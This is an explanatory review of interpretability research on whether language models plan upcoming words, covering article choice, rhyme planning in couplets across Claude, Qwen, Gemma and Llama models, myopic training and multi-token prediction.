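The Spanish prompts activated few planning features, and some of those represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese. In Chinese, they suppressed the planning features of one prompt and inserted those of another. This generally worked better in larger models, but about half the effect remained when they froze the other features. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun may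 promote them directly.

### Does the effect extend beyond Qwen?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. For a pair of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they calculated the average difference in activations between questions that suggest one and questions that suggest the other. They then used that difference to steer the model at a single position near the end of a new question. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "heart" more frequent in the answers and shifted the articles from "an" towards "a". This effect appeared in all 23 models, but when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering rarely made the other as common as it was in answers to questions that suggested it.

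Maar and colleagues found the effect in models with 1 billion parameters, while the smallest Qwen-3 models in the other study never predicted "an". These results don't conflict, because Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in how often each article appears, and a model can show that shift even if it seldom chooses the right article unaided.

Their version of the is/are task, on Gemma3 27B, gave weaker results. In one question, 4 of 7 keys are lost and the model has to say how many are left. When they steered it from the correct answer, "3", towards "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt never made it write "1", so the verb alone did not cause the wrong number. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, however, the same steering produced "is" in only 9.4% of answers and "1" in 9.0%. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb in 53% of answers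 but never changed the number, so it seems to have controlled the verb more than a planned number.

### A forecast of how the noun will sound

Even if a model has represented the next noun, it needs information about the noun's first sound to choose between "a" and "an". Spelling is not enough, because "hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this sound information in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the models' token embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before any processing, using only words whose spelling and sound agree. Across the three models, it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions. The classifier also provided a direction in the embedding space that separates vowel sounds from consonant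 sounds.

To test whether models use this direction, the researchers invented tokens that differed only along it and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing one. As the researchers moved a token towards the vowel side, the models switched from "a" to "an". The models can't have memorised an article for a token that never occurred in training. But the token was already in the prompt, so the models did not need to anticipate anything in this experiment.

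For that, Kim and Lee trained a linear map of the kind used in *Future Lens* to predict the word after the article from the hidden state just before the article. In the late layers, that word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time, well above the rate at randomly chosen positions. In Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was 82%, compared with 45% at random positions. As in the original *Future Lens* experiments, these results come from favourable cases, because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the word after it.

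They partly tested whether the models use the forecast. They ran the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to the sound of the forecast word. They then replaced the hidden state's value along this direction with the average value for the opposite article. At the best layer, this flipped 84–90% of the articles in the smaller models. In the 70B model, it flipped 80% of articles from "a" to "an" and 92% from "an" to "a". Replacing the information therefore changes "a" too, whereas Hanna and Ameisen saw almost no effect on "a" when they removed it. The method also flipped 75% of articles in a French model and 66% in an Italian one.

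I would be cautious about concluding that the models choose the article by consulting the forecast noun.

 

In their training text, the article always agrees with the sound of the next word, so a hidden state that is about to produce "an" also predicts a vowel. The map could have learned to rely on that cue. Reversing it would then give a direction that only makes the model write "an", and steering along that direction would flip the article whether or not the model had forecast a noun. The steering worked only in the final layers, later than the forecast appeared. This fits a model that forecasts first and chooses afterwards, but it fits the alternative explanation equally well. Kim and Lee note that their method does not identify the exact computation. A stronger test would steer towards a specific noun and check that the article and noun change together, as happened in Maar and colleagues'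 experiments.

### Choosing a rhyme at the line break

In a couplet, a planned word can influence more of the text, because a whole line comes before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers at Anthropic had expected the model to write the line without much forethought and look for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end.

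Researchers traced the circuit behind "rabbit" using a transcoder with 30 million features. Much of the circuit ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted the final word. To test whether the line break mattered, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

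The planned word also affected the middle of the line. In the circuit for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are typically active before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and had the model write the line again, it could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison. Backward planning predicts this kind of change, since "like a starving" would be a poor lead-in to "habit".

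They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead up to their new endings, but others, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", do so less well. One published line counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

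The 70% figure measures how often the last word changed, not how often the earlier words in the line led up to it. Injection shows only that the model can write towards a word that researchers have inserted. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about the model's own plans, but the detailed suppression results cover only one couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. More generally, they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe the published cases as a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist. Maar and colleagues add that outsiders can't reproduce the experiment because the model is closed. Hanna and Ameisen used a similar method on Qwen-3 and found little backward planning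 in couplets.

### Turning a hidden state into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that describes hidden states in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains it as a round trip involving three copies of the model. One copy stays unchanged and supplies the hidden states. Another, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The last copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared error of the round trip:

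L = E[ ‖h − R(V(h))‖² ]

Here h is the original hidden state, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to descriptions that allow better reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They remain readable largely because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during the later training. The descriptions still contain invented details. At the couplet's line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the poem. Anthropic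 therefore advises reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

The description also needs checking because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. It could have inferred a likely rhyme from what the hidden state encodes about the first line, even if Opus had not yet done so. On its own, the description is observational evidence, much like a probe's output.

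Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the hidden state at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some other lines were odd, such as one ending with a mouse "in a house of a cat".

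This result supports forward planning, since a change at the line break altered a word at the end of the next line. It is weaker evidence for backward planning, because in the example only "starving" changed before the final word, and a starving mouse would have made just as much sense.

In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description, rather than just adding a direction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they applied it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. In Opus, the plan may depend more on a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may lose part of it.

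## Why do studies of rhyme disagree about which models plan?

Researchers who study rhyming couplets have concluded that models plan from 1 billion parameters upward, that a 14-billion-parameter model barely plans, and that only one of fourteen models uses a plan at the line break. Much of this disagreement arises because they intervened in different places and defined planning differently. Their results mostly agree on where models store the rhyme, but conflict on whether the rhyme shapes the middle of the line in Qwen-3 models.

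### Looking back or carrying a plan forward

Suppose a model continues "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The hidden states at "fright" encode how the word sounds, and attention can retrieve them at any later point. The model could therefore write most of its line without regard to the rhyme, then retrieve the sound of "fright" near the end and pick a word that fits. Or it could work out the rhyme at the line break and carry it forward, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do.

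Changing the hidden state at "fright" alters the rhyme whether the model retrieves that state directly or uses it to build a plan that it carries forward. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change only the hidden state at the line break. If the rhyme changes, later positions must be getting information about it from the line break.

Even this doesn't show whether the model plans backward. A model might attend to "fright" two words into the line and generate the rest to fit the rhyme. Another might store the rhyme at the line break but not use it until the last word. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme.

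| Study | Models | Intervention | Measure of success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1B–32B | Add a steering vector at the last word of line one or at the line break | New rhyme appears; line leads up to it | Last word works in all models, line break clearly only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Swap rhyme features at the end of line one | New rhyme appears; line leads up to it | About 40% new rhymes in larger models, little sign of a lead-up |
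| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6B–70B | Patch the last word of line one or the line break | New rhyme appears | Line break works only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, base and instruction-tuned | Suppress features for a later word | Planned word disappears and earlier words change | No planning in one couplet, planning in 13 of 60 coding tasks |

### Steering at the end of the first line

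Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those rhyming with "light", and 105 first lines for each group. To switch from one rhyme to another, they steered at a single token, as in their article experiments, with 1.5 times the average difference between the two groups' hidden states. They used the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, and sampled 50 second lines for each test prompt.

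In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. The main exceptions were models that already rhymed poorly. But the last word of the first line was the only place where steering worked in every model, and steering there would also change the rhyme in a model that doesn't plan and only looks back at that word when it reaches the end of the second line. The change of rhyme alone therefore doesn't show that planning starts at 1 billion parameters.

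Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also objects to using the same multiplier for every model, because the steering vectors in one Gemma model were about 29 times as long as those in a small Llama model. This difference in length matters less than it might seem, because a multiplier of 1.5 always means 1.5 times the average difference between two rhymes, and Gemma's hidden states may simply be larger. But the same multiplier could still affect models differently for reasons unrelated to planning.

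The better evidence from Maar and colleagues concerns the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such lines lead up to their rhymes, the researchers deleted the first line, so that the model had no earlier rhyme to match. They also deleted the last word of the second line and had the model supply a new one.

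In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance. In lines written under steering, the new rhyme came back at close to the same rate. It is not obvious why this would happen if the rhyme had no effect until the last word, although shared subject matter could contribute. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning, so steering towards their rhyme may also steer the line towards their topic.

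A model could also prepare for a rhyme only a few words ahead, without planning the whole line. For example, "golden" makes "light" more likely whatever the rest of the line contains. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B (units within a layer that each have their own attention pattern) accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced the output only towards the end of the second line.

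### Which models use the line break?

Ma and Rui first tested whether probes could decode the rhyme at the line break. They gave the models first lines from 1,200 couplets and trained the probes to predict the last word of the line each model wrote. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at positions in the second line.

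One study compared the line break with the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the probe's advantage at the line break grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clear in the largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. However, the line break may encode the rhyme simply because attention has retrieved the previous word, even if no later position uses that information.

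Ma and Rui patched hidden states between first lines that differed only in their last word. The two words had similar meanings, such as "fright" and "fear", so the patch changed the rhyme but little else. They used five pairs. For each pair, layer and position, they sampled 20 versions of the second line and counted how many rhymed with the last word of the other first line.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in early layers but became much less effective around layer 30. Patching the line break started to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. This is consistent with the model copying the rhyme from the last word to the line break around layer 30, after which changing the last word would no longer change the copy.

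In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked across the layers, but patching the line break had almost no effect. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once at the line break, they got the new rhyme in 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% in the other thirteen models. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore encoded the rhyme at the line break without detectably using it there.

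Researchers traced the copying from the last word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. They changed the last word, recorded what these heads then wrote to the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, about 90% of the rate from replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching any single head at the line break.

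### What five prompt pairs leave uncertain

Twenty samples per pair give a rough estimate for that pair, but not for other couplets. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%, and even this may be too narrow, because Ma and Rui calculated it by resampling the same five pairs, which leaves out other kinds of couplets. The peak rate is probably also somewhat too high because they selected the best of many layers.

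The result for the five heads is uncertain for the same reason. The interval for their share of the effect extends past 100%, and the model might use different heads for other rhymes.

The difference between the three largest models is better supported. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison by steering between ten rhymes, with 100 training prompts per rhyme and 20 new prompts for each pair of rhymes. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85–95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B across layers 30–40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

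Maar and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma3 27B but not in any Qwen or Llama model. They also found this effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the patching study, neither Gemma3 12B nor the 70B Llama model showed the effect. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which models use the line break.

Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone, either. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the last word or only the line break, the model still rhymed well, and it did badly only when they blocked both. But the second line led up to the rhyme most strongly when the model could attend to both positions, so the two may reinforce each other.

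At the line break, Gemma may also store something closer to a sound than to a word. Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which share a rhyme. This changed how often a given word appeared by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than switching between rhymes. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues could often make Claude end a line with a particular word. "Planning a rhyme" can therefore mean representing a sound or representing a particular word.

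### Two meanings of "planning site"

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported finding Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In these models, as in Claude, injecting a rhyme word worked at only one position. But that position was the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, whereas in Claude it was the line break, with most of a line still to write. Jacopin corrected the claim in July 2026 and now calls the position in Gemma and Llama a "commitment site".

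If injecting features changes the rhyme only at the position just before it, that is not evidence of planning. The injected features directly promote a word, so they naturally have the most influence right before the model produces the rhyming word. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin found that randomly chosen features also tended to have their greatest effect there, although the effect was much smaller.

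To match the experiment on Claude more closely, Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. In a typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", "around" was the injected word and "out" kept the original rhyme.

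Those features might have been the wrong ones for controlling a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced Gemma's entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The hidden states at the two line breaks did differ, so they encoded something about the preceding word, but as in most of Ma and Rui's models, that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

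### How Qwen-3 looks back

Hanna and Ameisen described the process of looking back in more detail. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowel had to match. They then used transcoders to trace how the models produced the successful rhymes.

The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Around halfway through that line in the main example, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, which other features marked. The sound features there then activated similar ones in the second line, which eventually promoted a rhyming word.

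To test this account, near the start of the second line Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for an approaching line ending. All but the smallest model then produced a rhyme more than two words early on average, and sometimes added more rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the same features were made strongly negative, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously always rhymed. These results fit the patching study, in which Qwen3 models relied on the last word of the first line.

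Hanna and Ameisen also tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the features of another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They call this forward planning. However, they intervened at the position the model later attends to, so the model could produce this result without carrying a plan through the line. Maar and colleagues reported much the same finding for steering at the last word.

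### Does Qwen-3 lead up to its rhymes?

The two studies disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen took the lines that Qwen-3 had written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. If the steered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the unsteered lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. Steering did change the middle of the line in the larger models, but apparently not in a way that made the new rhyme much more likely.

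Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found that the models' lines did lead up to the rhyme. The results may differ partly because this study removed the first line before the model generated a new last word, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered it. The model could then get the rhyme from the first line regardless of how well the second line prepared for it, which may have hidden a weak effect.

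Their interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the sound features their search found, and they say it missed a fair number. Steering with an average difference in hidden states also changes whatever else distinguishes the two groups of lines, which may include information that helps the model prepare for the rhyme. Removing the first line from Hanna and Ameisen's steered couplets and repeating their test would show whether the choice of test explains the conflict.

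Hanna and Ameisen's other results suggest that Qwen-3 sometimes prepares for a rhyme a few words ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the phrase containing that word, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". The researchers also used such features to steer the models in ordinary stories. In the 14B model, about 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the word with a suitable lead-up, such as "had a recurring dream". Preparing a few words ahead is compatible with the positive results from Maar and colleagues, but it is much less than planning a whole line.

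### A stricter test, in poems and code

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as evidence of planning only if it directly promotes the specific planned word and suppressing it both removes that word and changes the text leading up to it. They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features much as transcoders do.

The instruction-tuned model followed the line about the carrot from the experiments on Claude with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model had improvised.

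This is compatible with the finding that steering changes rhymes in small models. At the end of the first line, a model could represent the required sound but not yet the word "habit", and so fail this test. A single couplet is also too little evidence to tell how often the model would improvise on others.

The same model did pass the test on some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues selected 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and assigned neither label to the other 36. One exercise required sorting pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

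The comma depends on what comes later, much as "an" depends on "accountant". But the features for "1" might also represent the instruction to use the second element. Suppressing them could then stop the model from following that instruction, which would change the comma and the later "1" even if the model had not planned the "1".

The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it had features for two competing versions of a formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong version, the model wrote the correct one. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improves a planning ability that the base model already has. But the planning tasks may have been harder, and the researchers included only tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned models on planning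 and improvisation tasks of similar difficulty would help separate these explanations.

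## Does the training objective make a model look ahead?

Ordinary training can reward a language model for preparing information it will need many tokens later, even though each prediction concerns only the next token. But much of what probes find about upcoming tokens seems to come from features that also help predict the next one. Training a model to predict several tokens at once makes it much better at some artificial planning problems, but the results on ordinary text are mixed. No published study appears to have tested whether training this way changes how a model refuses.

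### How a later token can shape an earlier hidden state

In training, a model reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is high when the probability is low. The training program adds up the losses and calculates the gradient of the total, which shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would change the total. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

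Because attention draws on earlier hidden states, the loss at one position also depends on the processing at earlier positions. This is easier to see if each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If Lⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i reward the model for using position i to predict the next token, while those with j > i reward it for computing something at position i that lowers the loss later. In the couplet "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that dawn would end the night," the sound of "fright" does little to help predict the comma after it. But it helps predict "night", so the loss at the end of the second line rewards the model for encoding that sound at "fright".

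In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine use the term "pre-caching" for a model computing something now that is useful only later. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that features that help with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. In "Madison Square Garden is located in", a representation of New York City helps to predict "New" and is still useful for "York", so the model would have it even if training didn't reward preparing for later tokens.

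Pre-caching is broader than planning. A model can prepare for a rhyme by encoding how "fright" sounds, without having chosen "night" or any other word.

### Removing the reward for preparation

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically". A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training leaves out the terms with j > i, so it isn't trained to make earlier hidden states useful for later predictions. The more a task depends on pre-caching, the worse a myopic model should perform compared with an ordinary one.

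They first built a task that almost requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer model can do this by computing one sine at each position in its first layer and adding up ten of them in its second. But computing the sine at a position doesn't help produce the answer at that position, so myopic training doesn't reward it. A myopic model would have to compute all ten sines at once in a single layer.

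| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sines. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary models' first layer. The probes could not have calculated it themselves, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to prepare something that it will usually not use.

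On natural text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, and its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of attending to earlier text. They also trained a model only to predict the next token, using the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens barely worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

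They then fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both ordinarily and myopically. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. But these models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap could reflect what larger models lose when training stops rewarding something they have already learned. The texts were only 64 tokens long, too short to show any preparation for the end of a long reply.

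Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because they would compute only what helps predict the next token. As the performance gap between myopic and ordinary models grows, developers would have to give up more performance to use myopic ones.

### Where information about the next few tokens comes from

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may also compute it at positions where the feature has no use.

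Researchers trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and studied how it represented squares that did not affect the next move. The reward for predicting the next move had no detectable effect on these representations. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both strengthened them, and circuit sharing had the larger estimated effect. A hidden state can therefore contain information that doesn't help predict the next token, even if the model hasn't learned to prepare that information for later.

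Rofin and colleagues repeated the myopic experiment with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as large as in GPT-2. The importance of pre-caching evidently depends on more than parameter count. Myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as ordinary ones, so the ability they lacked must have been something other than simple syntax.

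Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained linear maps, like those in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. The maps relied more on features that mainly affected the next prediction than on features that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the hypothesis that features computed to predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

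This is good evidence about why probes can predict the next few tokens of ordinary text. It is weaker evidence against planning, because a feature can prepare for later text without making a particular token readable. For example, a feature for the sound of "fright" can prepare for a rhyme without revealing which rhyming word will follow. An average over ordinary text could also miss planning that occurs only in certain tasks. The features with the largest share of their effect on later tokens often related to code or other formal text, as did those with the smallest share.

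### Does tuning on human feedback add foresight?

Developers often train models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Because RLHF scores whole replies rather than single tokens, it could encourage a model to look further ahead. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 7B before and after RLHF. They trained linear probes to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one in text each model had written itself. The probes were more accurate on the RLHF model.

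But RLHF had also made the text easier to predict. While writing, RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common phrase of about ten words appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's replies to a prompt. Longer phrases recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them. Li and colleagues describe these phrases as an implicit blueprint for the reply.

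A model could produce such a blueprint without planning. If it compares Python and JavaScript in nearly the same words every time, a probe can predict the next phrase from the topic and the current phrase. Li and colleagues attribute the probes' higher accuracy to the more predictable text. Probes on the base model also predicted the RLHF model's text better than probes on the RLHF model predicted the base model's text, which fits this explanation.

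One argument is that a model has to make its own future text predictable to write long, coherent replies. Even if this is true, predictable text doesn't show that the model planned it. Comparing probes only on tokens that are equally predictable for both models would be a fairer test of foresight.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, proposed a more direct way to reward foresight. In multi-token prediction, the model has to predict the next n tokens from each position. The two losses are:

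Next-token: L₁ = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Multi-token: Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log Pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and Pᵢ is the prediction for the token i positions ahead. Each Pᵢ comes from its own output head, a small set of layers on top of the layers that all the heads share. When n = 1, the losses are the same.

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next-token loss trains the model to predict "New". A two-token loss also trains it to predict "York" from the same hidden state, using an extra output head, before it has seen "New". Ordinary training can shape that hidden state to help predict "York" too, but only through attention from a later position. After training, the extra head can be removed and the model can write one token at a time as usual.

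### Why the first step of a path is the hard one

The path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan shows where this could help. Several routes lead away from a start node, and only one reaches the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and the goal. If the routes are 5→2→9→4 and 5→7→1→3 and the goal is 3, the model should answer 5, 7, 1, 3.

| Node to predict | Given the correct nodes so far | Given only the prompt and the start |
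|---|---|---|
| 7 | Trace a whole route to choose between 2 and 7 | Find the connection that leads to 1 |
| 1 | Find the connection that leaves 7 | Find the connection that leads to 3 |
| 3 | Find the connection that leaves 1 | Copy the goal from the prompt |

The middle column describes next-token training. When the model predicts 1, the correct 7 is already in its input, so it only has to look up one connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to choose a route. Only the first step could help, but its correct answer doesn't reveal the chain of connections behind it. The model ends up choosing a route at random and following it correctly.

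The right-hand column shows how predicting further ahead could help. From the start, the model can find the last node by copying the goal, then work backwards one simple lookup at a time.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reviews the original experiments, in which none of the three models tested beat chance, even with only two routes. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict every node from the prompt. This worked in some settings but not consistently.

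A model that fails this task may still be able to find the path if it can write out its reasoning first. For this reason, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which uses similar graphs to study internal planning, trains models only on the final answer.

### Results on code and ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. Multi-token prediction made the small models worse and the large ones better. The 13-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 12% more problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 17% more on another, MBPP, than the one trained with next-token prediction.

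Predicting further ahead did not always help more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict only the next token solved 30.0% of MBPP problems on the first attempt. Training to predict four tokens raised this to 33.8%, but training to predict eight gave 30.7%. In models trained on natural language, four-token prediction improved summaries but slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice tests. On school mathematics problems, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

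Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the method helps because it gives more weight to "choice points", tokens that decide how the rest of the text will go. These resemble the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found. Suppose a model that predicts three tokens at a time reaches a choice point that is hard to predict. It predicts that token from three earlier positions. From positions before the choice, it also predicts the following token twice and the one after that once. The difficulty of the choice therefore affects six terms of the loss, compared with three for an ordinary token. Under next-token training, each kind of token affects one term.

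But better code alone doesn't show that a model plans. In another experiment, small models had to complete made-up names that had appeared earlier in a story. Two-token prediction helped models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million. Gloeckle and colleagues think it helps small models learn to move information between positions, and that next-token training is enough once they have learned this. Some of the improvement on code could have a similar cause.

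### How it could teach a model to plan

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied routes that never appear in the training data, such as a route from A to C when the data contains only paths from A to B and from B to C. They cite earlier work in which next-token models were over 90% accurate when the training paths covered a pair of nodes fairly directly, but only about 60% accurate when the model had to combine more of those paths.

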